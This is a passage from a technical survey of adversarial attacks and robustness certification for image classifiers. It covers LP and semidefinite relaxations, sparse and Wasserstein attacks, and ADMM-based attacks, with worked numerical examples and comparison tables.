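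In the example, the margin has a slope of −1 in both y1 and y2, and each unit halves it. The slopes at the input are then (−1, 0), which has an ℓ1 norm of 1. Each of the two unstable units subtracts a further 2 × ½ = 1, so the bound is 2.5 − 1 − 2 = −0.5, which here equals the optimum of the linear program. The ε term is the same dual-norm term that appears in the linearised attack. Subtracting the terms for the unstable units makes the bound valid over the whole perturbation budget.

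Because the bound takes so little computation, Wong and Kolter could train networks to improve it. Their convolutional digit classifier has a test error provably below 5.8% under any ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1. The provable error bounds are much worse for networks that were not trained this way.

### When the relaxed optimum is an attack

Solving the relaxation also yields a perturbation, the δ at which the relaxed margin is lowest. For the simplified relaxation with an ℓ∞ budget, Zhu and colleagues give it as

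δ = −ε·sign(s),

where s is the vector of slopes that reach the input. This has the form of the signed gradient step, with the slopes of the relaxed network in place of the real gradient.

δ is an attack only if it changes the real network's label. In the example, δ = (1, 0) gives a real margin of 0.5, so the label stays the same. The relaxed margin was −0.5 because the relaxation allowed two outputs of 1.5 that the real units would not produce from that input. The true minimum margin lies between these two values. If they had been equal, δ would have been the worst perturbation in the budget.

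A perturbation can also work when the relaxed solution is infeasible. If the constant in the margin is 1.9 instead of 2.5, the relaxed minimum is −1.1 and the real margin at δ = (1, 0) is −0.1, so the label still changes, although the real margin is much closer to zero than the relaxation predicted. Feasibility guarantees that the predicted margin is the real one, but when the solution is infeasible, δ must be run through the network to check whether it changes the label. It may not, because the relaxed minimum tends to fall where the triangles are loosest, which need not be where the real margin is lowest.

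Zhu and colleagues used the gap between the relaxed and real margins as a training penalty. A second penalty, which compares the relaxed and real inputs of each unit, worked better, and both gave higher certified accuracy than training without them. They also constructed a small network in which the simplified relaxation is exact for many inputs even though some units are unstable, so a bound can be tight without removing the unstable units.

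### Replacing lines with products

Raghunathan and colleagues relax the ReLU differently. They first rewrite y = max(0, x) exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y(y − x) = 0.

The last condition makes y equal to either 0 or x, and the first two make it the larger of these. All the non-convexity now lies in products of variables. To remove it, they collect the number 1, the inputs and the unit outputs in one vector v and form the matrix P = vvᵀ, whose entries are the pairwise products. Every constraint is linear in these entries. For example, y(y − x) = 0 requires the entry for y² to equal the entry for xy, and the range l ≤ x ≤ u becomes x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

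The remaining non-convex condition is that P has rank one, so it is the outer product of a vector with itself. Raghunathan and colleagues drop this condition and require only that P be positive semidefinite, which means that wᵀPw is nonnegative for every vector w. The result is a semidefinite program, which is convex.

Without the rank condition, the entry for x² can be larger than the square of the entry for x. For the single unit with l = −1, u = 3 and x = 1, the x² entry can be as large as 5, and the output can reach (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.62, which is looser than the triangle's limit of 1.5. With several units the comparison reverses, because the triangles bound y1 and y2 separately, while the semidefinite constraint on P bounds them jointly. In the two-unit example, the semidefinite limit on y1 + y2 is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, compared with 3 for the triangles and a true maximum of 2. The margin 2.5 −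 y1 − y2 is then at least about 0.09, which certifies the input.

The semidefinite program's advantage over the linear program grows with the size of the network. For d inputs, m hidden units and random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear program's bound on the sum of the outputs is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m and d both equal n, the linear bound grows at least as fast as n², and the semidefinite bound at most as fast as n^1.5.

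They tested the relaxations on 1,000 digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. One network had been trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, one with PGD, and one with an earlier semidefinite bound from the same researchers' *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018). The table gives the share of digits that PGD fooled and the shares that each relaxation failed to certify:

| Training method | Fooled by PGD | Uncertified, semidefinite program | Uncertified, linear program |
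|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier semidefinite bound | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| PGD | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The true error under attack lies between the PGD column and either of the others. The linear program is useful only on the network trained for it. In that network, 20% of the hidden units are unstable for a typical input, compared with 75% in the network trained with the earlier semidefinite bound. The 100% in the last row is partly due to the choice of l and u, which came from interval arithmetic in a four-layer network. That choice does not explain the 97%, because interval arithmetic is exact for a single hidden layer.

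The earlier semidefinite program bounds the gradient over all inputs, so it needs to be solved only once per network. It applies only to two-layer networks, and it left 35% of the digits uncertified on its own network. The newer semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per digit on a four-core processor, and the linear program took about five. Some of the uncertified digits may be vulnerable, since their average margin after PGD was 1.2, compared with 4.5 for the certified digits.

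### Turning a semidefinite solution into an attack

A positive semidefinite matrix with rank above one does not correspond to a single perturbation, so an attacker has to round it to one. In *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) first do this for classifiers whose label is the sign of a quadratic polynomial. They draw δ from a Gaussian distribution in which the average product of any two entries of δ equals the corresponding matrix entry. Since the polynomial has no terms beyond products of two entries of δ, its average over the draws equals the semidefinite optimum, which is at least as large as the true maximum. A fixed share of the draws reach or exceed that average.

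The drawback is that some entries of δ may exceed the budget ε. The largest of n Gaussian entries is typically about √(log n) times the usual size. With high probability, the method therefore either finds an adversarial perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of at most C·ε·√(log n), for some constant C, or proves that none exists within ε. Finding the exact maximum within ε is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Awasthi and colleagues argue from known results on quadratic optimisation that even reducing the √(log n) factor is unlikely to be possible.

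For a two-layer ReLU network, the relaxation uses the identity max(0, t) = (|t| + t)/2. Where |t| helps the attacker, it is replaced with the maximum of s·t over s between −1 and 1, which introduces products of s and δ that the matrix can represent. Where |t| works against the attacker, linear constraints suffice. The rounding is similar, but the √(log n) guarantee no longer applies.

Awasthi and colleagues tested this attack on a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden units, adversarially trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. To keep the rounded perturbations within that budget, they solved the program with a budget of only 0.021. The attack succeeded on 297 of 300 digits that PGD had fooled and on 244 of 800 that had withstood PGD. With a budget of 0.01, it succeeded on all 138 digits that PGD had fooled and on 45 of the 100 remaining digits whose top two scores were closest. They tried only the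 runner-up label for each digit, so trying every label could only raise these numbers.

Each program took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer. The attacks were not given equal computing time, and many more PGD restarts might also have fooled some of the 244 digits. Still, 30% is a large share of the images that a PGD test would have counted as robust.

Balda and colleagues study a similar problem in regression, where a network outputs numbers instead of a label and an attacker wants to change them as much as possible. They linearise the network and maximise ‖Jδ‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε, where J is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. The maximum, divided by ε, is the ∞-to-2 norm of J. With an ℓ2 budget, the solution is an eigenvector. With an ℓ1 budget, the solution changes only the input entry whose column in J is longest. The ℓ∞ version has its maximum at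 a corner of a cube with 2^n corners, and finding that corner is NP-hard.

They suggest approximating the norm with a semidefinite program but do not test this, and warn that it scales badly with input size. The resulting bound would also hold only for the linearised network. Awasthi and colleagues relax the ReLUs themselves, so a negative optimum in their program certifies the real two-layer network.

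### The barrier for single-unit relaxations

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU considered alone. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that a family of methods, including those that start from the dual of the original non-convex problem, can do no better than the linear program with the tightest relaxation for each unit. Better solvers alone therefore cannot improve these methods' bounds beyond that limit.

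They then used more than 22 years of processor time to solve that best linear program on digit and CIFAR-10 networks, but it improved only slightly on Wong and Kolter's quick bound. The smallest perturbations that PGD found were still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified minimum. In principle, the certified minimum could be too low, or PGD could have missed smaller perturbations.

One response is to relax a unit together with the separate inputs that enter its sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) solves the triangle program, finds the most violated extra inequality for each unit and adds it to the program. In the two-unit example, δ1 is at most 1, so y1 cannot exceed 1 + δ2 and y2 cannot exceed 1 − δ2. Adding these two inequalities gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2, which is exact. The triangles give a looser bound because they use only the sums δ1 + δ2 and δ1 − δ2.

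Semidefinite relaxations also avoid the barrier, but they are large. A digit classifier with 200 ReLUs needs a matrix of about 986 × 986, or nearly a million entries. Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, write the matrix as UUᵀ, where U has only r columns, and solve for U. In their experiments r never had to exceed 10, so U has at most about 10,000 unknowns.

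The problem in U is not convex, so a solver could return a poor local minimum, which would not provide a valid lower bound. Chiu and Zhang therefore insert the solver's dual variables into a formula that gives a valid lower bound for any values of those variables. If the bound is too weak, they add a column to U, which provides a new direction for improvement, and solve again.

They re-examined three of Salman and colleagues' digit networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units, using ℓ2 budgets. The table counts images out of the first 1,000 that the network classified correctly, with the average time per image in brackets. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2021 and 2022, had a limit of 300 seconds.

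| Network and ℓ2 budget | PGD failed to fool | Certified, low-rank method | Certified, α,β-CROWN | Certified, best linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
| Adversarially trained, 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| Normally trained, 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156 s) | 124 (253 s) | 37 (19 s) |

In the first row, at most 12 of the 774 images could fall to a stronger attack, so PGD was almost optimal and the looseness lay in the linear program. This mostly answers the question left open by Salman and colleagues' gap, at least for that network and budget. The uncertainty is greater at larger budgets, with 104 images undecided in the last row. These networks are also very small, and guaranteeing that the low-rank method closes the gap to the full semidefinite program can require r to grow like √n, where n counts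 the inputs and units, which would remove much of its computational advantage.

### Faster solvers and exact answers

ADMM can solve the linear relaxation of a larger network. The constraints in the triangle program are linear equations between layers and a separate triangle for each unit. ADMM can copy each layer's values and alternate between two steps. One step satisfies the equations, and the other uses a formula to move each unit's input and output to the nearest point of its triangle. Updates to the dual variables then drive the copies toward equality. The verification method DeepSplit uses ADMM in this way.

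Splitting changes how quickly a solver approaches the optimum but not the optimum itself, so the barrier remains. If the solver stops early while the copies still disagree, they do not satisfy the relaxed constraints, and their margin is not a valid bound. The dual variables can still provide a valid bound, as in Wong and Kolter's method.

Exact verifiers get past the barrier by splitting cases. They pick an unstable unit and solve two problems, one with its input at or above zero and one with its input at or below zero. The unit is linear in both, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation. Once no unstable units remain, the linear program describes the network exactly, and a solution with a negative margin is a genuine adversarial perturbation. But k unstable units can produce 2^k cases.

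For this reason, verifiers often run ordinary attacks first. NeuralSAT, the verifier in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), runs two attack algorithms before splitting, because one successful perturbation is enough to disprove robustness. The paper's benchmarks included 144 problems on residual networks with about 11,000 units, and 72 of these problems had no known answer.

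The search time depends heavily on which unit the verifier splits first. *Learning to Split* (2025) trains a reinforcement-learning policy to make that choice as the search proceeds. The policy solved more problems than the built-in rules of Marabou, an exact verifier, and reduced the average time by 6% to 56%, depending on the setting. A 56% reduction slightly more than doubles the speed, but each additional unstable unit can double the number of cases.

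## Replacing hard limits on the perturbation with tractable ones

Even with a linear classifier, the limit on δ can make the problem hard to solve. A limit on the number of changed entries is not convex, and some convex limits take a lot of computation to enforce.

### Why ℓ1 stands in for the count

Minimising the ℓ0 count means choosing which entries to change, and there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose just five pixels in a digit image. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) note that the problem is NP-hard in general and minimise the ℓ1 norm instead.

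The ℓ1 norm can replace the count of changed entries because, when each entry is bounded, it is, up to scaling, the count's convex envelope, the largest convex function that never exceeds it. Suppose each entry can change by at most B in either direction. An entry adds 0 to the count if it stays the same and 1 otherwise. A convex function that never exceeds this contribution is at most 0 at zero and at most 1 at ±B, so between those points it cannot exceed |δ_i|/B. Since |δ_i|/B is itself convex and never exceeds the contribution, it is the envelope for that entry. Summing over the entries gives ‖δ‖₁/B. This shrinks toward zero as B grows, so without a bound the envelope would be zero everywhere.

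The smallest possible ℓ1 size, divided by B, is therefore a lower bound on the number of entries that must change. But the perturbation with the smallest ℓ1 size may change more entries than necessary. Suppose x0 = (0.1, 0.5), the margin is 0.6 and the gradient is (3, 2). The entries can fall by at most 0.1 and 0.5. The ℓ1 solution lowers the first entry by the full 0.1 because its slope is steeper, which removes 0.3 of the margin. It then lowers the second entry by 0.15 to remove the rest. This perturbation, (−0.1, −0.15), has an ℓ1 size of 0.25. Lowering only the second entry, by 0.3, would also remove the whole margin, but that perturbation has a larger ℓ1 size of 0.3.

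The plain ℓ1 norm gives the wrong answer here because it treats both entries as if they could move equally far. With separate bounds, the envelope for decreasing entries is |δ1|/0.1 + |δ2|/0.5, and its minimum is at (0, −0.3), which is the sparsest solution. When there is only one linear boundary, the number of changed entries is easy to minimise. The attacker calculates how much each entry alone could lower the margin, here 0.3 and 1.0, and changes the entries with the largest reductions first until the total is enough to cross the boundary. The problem becomes hard when the boundary curves or when several linear conditions apply at once, as in a targeted attack, where an entry that helps against one rival label may not help against another.

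When fewer entries change, the changes also tend to be larger. In the example, the one-entry solution has an ℓ2 norm of 0.3, compared with 0.18 for the ℓ1 solution, so the linear approximation has to hold over a longer distance.

### SparseFool

Modas and colleagues first tried DeepFool with ℓ1 steps. It fooled VGG-16, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, on almost 100% of images and changed only 0.037% of the pixels on average, but it pushed pixel values outside their valid range. Clipping these values reduced the fooling rate to 13%, and clipping inside each iteration did not help. Clipping matters less for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, which spread small changes over almost every pixel.

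SparseFool therefore includes the box constraint when it computes each step:

1. Run ordinary ℓ2 DeepFool from the current point to find a nearby point on the decision boundary.
2. Use the gradient there to approximate the boundary with a flat surface.
3. Move the entry with the steepest slope until the input reaches that surface or the entry reaches the end of its range. In the second case, leave the entry there and continue with the next steepest.
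4. Run the network on the result. If the label is unchanged, return to step 1.

The third step solves the linearised ℓ1 problem exactly, so in the two-entry example it gives (−0.1, −0.15). SparseFool has one setting, which moves the flat surface further past the boundary. With a larger value, the method takes fewer iterations but changes more pixels.

The table compares SparseFool with two other attacks. JSMA chooses pixels by a saliency score, and the one-pixel attack uses an evolutionary search that starts with one pixel and allows more until it succeeds. Each cell gives the median share of pixels changed and the average time per image.

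| Network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.66%, 0.14 s | 4.85%, 0.66 s | 9.43%, 310 s |
| VGG-19 (CIFAR-10) | 1.07%, 0.34 s | 2.25%, 6.28 s | 0.15%, 103 s |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 1.27%, 0.69 s | 3.91%, 8.73 s | 0.20%, 167 s |

On ResNet-18, SparseFool changed about 13 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, while the evolutionary search typically needed only two. Modas and colleagues explain that SparseFool solves the ℓ1 version of a linearised problem, and that the solution is often suboptimal unless the image is close to the decision boundary. They ran the slower evolutionary search on only 100 images, but a sixfold difference is too large to be explained by the small sample. On images of digits, the evolutionary search did worse than SparseFool, so it doesn't reliably find the minimum either.

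SparseFool fooled four ImageNet networks on every image, changing 0.21% of the pixels on average (roughly 100 in a 224 × 224 photograph) and taking about seven seconds. Setting the same number of randomly chosen values to black or full brightness changed the label only 10% to 18% of the time. Individual changes can be conspicuous, but in a test on 100 photographs, limiting them to about ±25 of the 255 brightness levels hardly increased the number of pixels needed. Such a limit also gives most pixels the same range of change, and the plain ℓ1 size is the right envelope when those ranges are equal.

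### Formulas that give up convexity

An alternative is to keep the count, or something closer to it than ℓ1, and look for a step that is still easy to compute. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, minimise the classification loss plus λ‖δ‖₀ and limit the size of each change. In each iteration, they replace the loss with its linear approximation plus a quadratic term with weight L/2, which penalises moving far from the current point. The problem then separates into one small problem per entry. Let s be the change that a plain gradient step would give an entry, and let a be the allowed value closest to s. Keeping the entry costs λ + (L/2)(s − a)², and cancelling it costs (L/2)s². The solution is therefore

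δ_i = a if s² − (s − a)² > 2λ/L, and δ_i = 0 otherwise.

This is hard thresholding. If 2λ/L = 0.01, a change of 0.12 stays at 0.12 and a change of 0.08 becomes 0. The ℓ1 shrinkage in the elastic-net attack would shrink every surviving change. The result of hard thresholding also depends on how far each entry can move. If an entry with s = 0.12 can move by only 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.0095, which is below 0.01, so the entry returns to zero.

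The formula solves each step exactly, but the whole attack is only guaranteed to approach a critical point, where no first-order improvement is possible. A small decrease in λ can also suddenly add many changed entries, so Zhu, Chen and Wang start with λ large enough to keep δ near zero and lower it in stages. Each stage starts from the previous solution and adds only a limited number of entries. They can also perturb the result to escape bad local minima. In targeted attacks with a 100% success rate and similar limits on each change, they report 43% fewer changes on CIFAR-10 and 75% fewer on ImageNet than earlier methods.

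A second substitute replaces the count with a smooth function:

Σ(1 − exp(−δ_i²/2σ²)).

With σ = 0.1, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.005, a change of 0.1 as 0.39 and a change of 0.4 as almost exactly 1. The function approaches the number of changed entries as σ approaches zero, and behaves like a multiple of the squared ℓ2 norm when σ is large. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) uses this function in an attack called ATOS, which can also treat a whole group of pixels as one entry.

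They also replace the ℓ∞ size, for a different reason. ℓ∞ is already convex, but its gradient involves only the largest change, so a gradient step reduces one entry and ignores another that is almost as large. A log-sum-exp function spreads the gradient over all the large entries:

(1/τ)·ln Σ exp(τ|δ_i|).

This log-sum-exp function is convex and exceeds the ℓ∞ size by at most ln(n)/τ, where n is the number of changes. For changes of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.02 with τ = 100, the first two receive 73% and 27% of the gradient, and the third receives almost none. With τ = 1,000, the first receives nearly all of it. Heshmati and colleagues subtract the largest change inside the exponentials to avoid huge numbers, and treat that maximum as a constant when they compute the gradient. They add the function to the objective with a weight, so they need no preset limit on each change.

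Using a non-convex smoothed count has two drawbacks. First, it loses the lower bound on the number of changed entries. The smoothed count never exceeds the true count, so its global minimum would still give such a bound, but a solver that stops at a stationary point may not have found that minimum. This matters little in an attack on a deep network, where the classification loss is non-convex anyway. Second, the answer depends on where the solver starts and how its settings change during the run.

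In the two-entry example, suppose that only changes bringing the linearised margin exactly to zero are allowed. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed count has a local minimum of 1.07 at the ℓ1 solution, (−0.1, −0.15), and a lower one of 0.99 close to (0, −0.3), so a solver that starts from the ℓ1 solution stays there. If σ then falls to 0.05, the first minimum disappears and the slope leads to the sparse solution. But if σ falls straight to 0.02, the slope at the ℓ1 solution is only about 0.001, and the solver will barely move. Reducing σ gradually works here, but it is not guaranteed to work on a deep network.

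### A convex limit that is hard to project onto

The Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness has to move to turn one image into another, and how far. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) introduced it as a limit on adversarial perturbations. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change individual pixels completely, which makes the ℓ∞ size large, but the Wasserstein distance is small because nothing moves far. Wong et al. scale each image so that its total brightness is 1. A radius of 0.1 then allows 10% of the brightness to move by one pixel.

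A transport plan Π moves an amount Π_ij from pixel i to pixel j, at a cost of C_ij per unit. Its row sums equal the original image and its column sums equal the perturbed one. The distance is the smallest possible total cost, ΣΠ_ij·C_ij. These conditions are linear, so the images within a given radius form a convex set. But PGD has to find the nearest image in that set after every step, and the plan for an n-pixel image has n² unknowns, or about a million for each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image.

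Projected Sinkhorn makes this faster by adding an entropy term, a multiple of ΣΠ_ij·log Π_ij, to the projection problem. The term favours plans that spread brightness widely, and it lets a solver handle the dual problem by repeating three updates. One formula rescales the rows of the plan, another adjusts the columns, and a Newton step adjusts the multiplier on the transport cost to keep the total within the allowed radius. Wong and colleagues also let brightness move only within a 5 × 5 square around each pixel, so the number of unknowns grows in proportion to n. On CIFAR-10, projecting a batch of 100 images took 30 to 40 iterations of about 0.02 seconds each. At a radius of 0.1, the attack reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%.

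The entropy term keeps the result inside the allowed set but moves it away from the nearest point. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) measured this error with two random 400-pixel images at a distance of 0.797 from each other. Projecting one exactly onto the ball of radius 0.5 around the other gives a point at a distance of 0.5 from the center, but projected Sinkhorn returned points at 0.267 to 0.437, depending on the weight of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the method moved it to a distance of 0.356 to 0.555. Smaller weights reduced the error until the computation failed numerically.

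In an attack, every such projection pulls the image back towards x0 and undoes much of the previous step. On digits with a budget of 0.5, the final perturbed images were on average only 0.11 from x0.

Wu and colleagues instead search over the transport plan itself, so the perturbed image is no longer a separate unknown. For a fixed penalty on transport, the solver can compute the nearest plan one row at a time, mainly by sorting. The solver raises the penalty if the plan exceeds the transport budget and lowers it if the plan is under budget. Halving the range of possible penalties 15 times was usually precise enough.

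Wu and colleagues also tried the Frank–Wolfe method, which minimises a linear approximation of the objective over the allowed set and then moves part of the way towards the solution. Because the set is convex, every point on the way is allowed, so the method needs no projection. For ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, the linear problem has the same closed-form solution as the fixed-budget linearised attack. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) finds that advanced variants improve substantially on the basic method, especially under ℓ1. For the Wasserstein distance, Wu and colleagues still need a small entropy term to recover a stable transport plan, but it causes much less error with Frank–Wolfe.

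The table gives each network's accuracy under attack. The Sinkhorn column uses the strongest setting that did not fail numerically.

| Dataset and radius | Projected Sinkhorn | Exact projection | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet (100 images), 0.005 | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

On the CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues had attacked, exact projection reduced accuracy to about 3% at a twentieth of the radius they had reported. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, each iteration of exact projection took between a seventh and a fifth as long as a Sinkhorn iteration, and the Frank–Wolfe step was two to three times faster than exact projection. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where Sinkhorn iterations were slightly faster than exact projection on another graphics card.

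Inexact projection may not explain the whole gap. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) also found that the original attack often used less than half its budget, but they kept the entropy term and changed the gradient step. At one radius, a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against the original attack kept 82% accuracy under it. Larger steps reduced this to 55%, and using the gradient instead of its signs reduced it to 20%. Wu and colleagues kept the original step size for their Sinkhorn baseline because larger steps often caused numerical overflow, so a better-tuned baseline would probably have narrowed the gap.

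The box constraint is also a problem here, because clipping a pixel removes brightness, which leaves the Wasserstein distance undefined unless the image is rescaled. Hu and colleagues found that clipping made images from their stronger attack exceed the allowed distance by 50% on average, so they built the pixel range into the projection. This raised the time to attack the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes, but starting each projection from the previous dual variables reduced it to 38. They also required the total brightness to stay the same, because the original distance doesn't measure it. Dividing every pixel by 30 leaves that distance at zero but made the adversarially trained digit network misclassify 86% of the test images.

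Wu and colleagues enforce the box only at the end, with a slower projection that satisfies both limits. This repair weakens the attack, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.2% to 3.4%. Their figures in the table include it but the Sinkhorn figures do not, so the comparison favours the older method. Repairing the image afterwards also does not necessarily find the strongest attack within both limits. On one digit-recognition network, accuracy under the repaired Frank–Wolfe attack rose from 4.8% to 39.6% as the budget grew from 0.1 to 0.5, although a larger budget would never weaken an ideal attack.

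That network had been trained against projected Sinkhorn. At a radius of 0.5, it kept 86.5% accuracy under that attack but only 0.6% under PGD with exact projection. A network trained with Frank–Wolfe kept 59.7% under the same PGD attack.

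## How ADMM splits an attack into easier steps

Many of the attacks described so far are designed for one measure of perturbation size and need substantial changes for another. For example, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack freezes pixels between runs, while their ℓ∞ attack repeatedly lowers a limit on the largest change. Zhao and colleagues cover ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ with one method. Their method uses two copies of the image, one for the network and one for the measure of size, so switching from ℓ2 to ℓ1 changes only one step of the attack.

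### From a price on disagreement to ADMM

The attack is targeted. Let D(x − x0) be the size of the perturbation, and let g(x) be 0 if the network gives the image x the target label t and infinity if it does not. The smallest perturbation minimises D(x − x0) + g(x) over valid images. Copying x into z turns this into

minimise D(x − x0) + g(z), subject to x = z and z inside the box.

The two terms now have separate variables, but the constraint x = z still connects them. A Lagrangian replaces that constraint with a price on disagreement, the dual variable u, which has one entry per pixel value:

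D(x − x0) + g(z) + uᵀ(x − z).

Dual ascent holds the multipliers u fixed while it minimises the Lagrangian over x and z independently. It then raises u_i where x_i is larger than z_i, lowers it where x_i is smaller, and repeats. This fails on an ℓ1 attack. The part of the Lagrangian that involves a single entry of x is |x_i − x0_i| + u_i·x_i. If u_i is between −1 and 1, the minimum is at the original value x0_i, and if u_i is outside that range, the expression has no minimum. So no value of u_i makes a change of, say, 0.2 the unique minimiser.

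The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty:

D(x − x0) + g(z) + uᵀ(x − z) + (ρ/2)‖x − z‖₂².

The quadratic penalty on x − z grows faster than any linear term, so the minimising x_i stays finite. But the penalty also couples x and z, and minimising over both at once is as hard as the original problem. ADMM therefore minimises over x with z fixed, then over z with the new x fixed, and finally adds ρ(x − z) to the multiplier u.

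The formulas are shorter with a scaled dual variable, s = u/ρ. Completing the square gives

uᵀ(x − z) + (ρ/2)‖x − z‖₂² = (ρ/2)‖x − z + s‖₂² − (ρ/2)‖s‖₂²,

and the last term doesn't affect the minimisation over x or z. One iteration is then:

1. **x-step:** x ← the minimiser of D(x − x0) + (ρ/2)‖x − z + s‖₂².
2. **z-step:** z ← the minimiser of g(z) + (ρ/2)‖x − z + s‖₂² inside the box.
3. **Dual update:** s ← s + x − z.

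The vector s is the running sum of the past differences x − z. If an entry of x stays above the same entry of z, that entry of s grows. The x-step keeps x close to z − s and the z-step keeps z close to x + s, so as the entry of s grows, it moves x down and z up in that entry until they meet.

Zhao and colleagues stop when ‖x − z‖₂² and the squared change in z since the last iteration are both below a tolerance. They need the second condition because the copies x and z can agree while both are still moving towards a better point. The error this condition limits is ρ times the change in z, so the same tolerance allows a larger error when ρ is large. The standard proof that ADMM reaches the optimum requires D and g to be convex, but g is not convex for a deep network.

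### Two iterations by hand

Take the earlier linear classifier, with a margin of 0.6 at x0 and the gradient (3, 1), and ignore the box. Let D be the squared ℓ2 size. It is convenient to track δ = x − x0 and to measure z from x0 as well, so that both start at (0, 0). The x-step then has the solution

δ = ρ(z − s)/(2 + ρ).

The z-step finds the point closest to δ + s where the margin is zero or less. If the margin at δ + s is m > 0, that point is δ + s − (m/10)·(3, 1), where (3, 1) is the gradient of the margin and 10 is its squared length.

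With ρ = 2, the first x-step leaves δ at (0, 0). The margin there is 0.6, so the z-step moves z to (−0.18, −0.06), and the dual update gives s = (0.18, 0.06). In the second iteration, z − s is (−0.36, −0.12) and the x-step halves it, so δ = (−0.18, −0.06). Now δ + s is (0, 0) again, so the z-step leaves z unchanged and the two copies, δ and z, agree. Their shared value is the smallest ℓ2 perturbation, which the closed-form solution gave directly.

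With ρ = 20, the first iteration is the same, but the second x-step multiplies (−0.36, −0.12) by 20/22 instead of one half and overshoots:

| Iteration | δ | z | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (−0.18, −0.06) | (0.18, 0.06) |
| 2 | (−0.327, −0.109) | (−0.18, −0.06) | (0.033, 0.011) |
| 3 | (−0.193, −0.064) | (−0.18, −0.06) | (0.019, 0.006) |
| 4 | (−0.181, −0.060) | (−0.18, −0.06) | (0.018, 0.006) |

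The error in δ then shrinks by a factor of 11 at each iteration. At the second iteration, z has stopped changing but δ is still far from the solution, so the test on z alone would have ended the run too early. With a very small ρ, such as 0.2, δ instead approaches the solution from below and takes about 50 iterations to come within 1% of it. Convergence is fast for ρ = 2 only because the first dual update happens to give s its final value. The unscaled dual variable u = ρs ends at (0.36, 0.12) for every ρ.

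Without the dual variable s, the copies would never become equal. For ρ = 2, δ would settle at (−0.09, −0.03), halfway to the boundary, and for ρ = 20 at about (−0.164, −0.055), still slightly short of it. The penalty alone would close the gap only as ρ goes to infinity, but with s the gap closes at any ρ.

The ℓ2 example doesn't show why ADMM is needed, since z has the right answer after one step. Under ℓ1, the boundary point nearest to x0 in Euclidean distance is no longer the solution. With ρ = 10, the ℓ1 x-step shrinks the change to each entry by 0.1 and sets smaller changes to zero. From the same first iteration, δ moves to (−0.26, −0.02), then to (−0.22, 0) and (−0.204, 0), and converges to the ℓ1 answer, (−0.2, 0). At the third iteration, z is (−0.202, 0.006), so if an attacker stopped there, δ would change one entry and z would change both. Only the z-step enforces the wrong label,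 so the attacker would have to run δ through the network to check that it is misclassified before using it.

### The step that handles the size

The x-step finds the δ that minimises D(δ) + (ρ/2)‖δ − v‖₂², where v = z − s − x0. This is the proximal step for D, and it doesn't involve the network. A larger ρ keeps δ closer to v but puts less weight on keeping the perturbation small.

For the squared ℓ2 size, setting the gradient to zero gives a weighted average of the original image and the other copy:

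x = (ρ(z − s) + 2x0)/(2 + ρ).

With ρ = 20, the value in Zhao and colleagues' ℓ2 attack, x0 has a weight of 9%. For the ℓ1 size, the solution is soft thresholding:

δ_i = sign(v_i)·max(|v_i| − 1/ρ, 0).

They set ρ to 10 for MNIST, 300 for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for ImageNet, so the threshold falls from 0.1 to about 0.003 and then to 0.0005. The ImageNet threshold is about an eighth of a brightness level on the 256-level scale, so each x-step trims very little, and the attack uses 80 ADMM iterations.

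For the ℓ0 count, the x-step is hard thresholding, which sets δ_i to zero if v_i² is below 2/ρ and to v_i otherwise. Zhu, Chen and Wang's attack also uses hard thresholding but limits each change.

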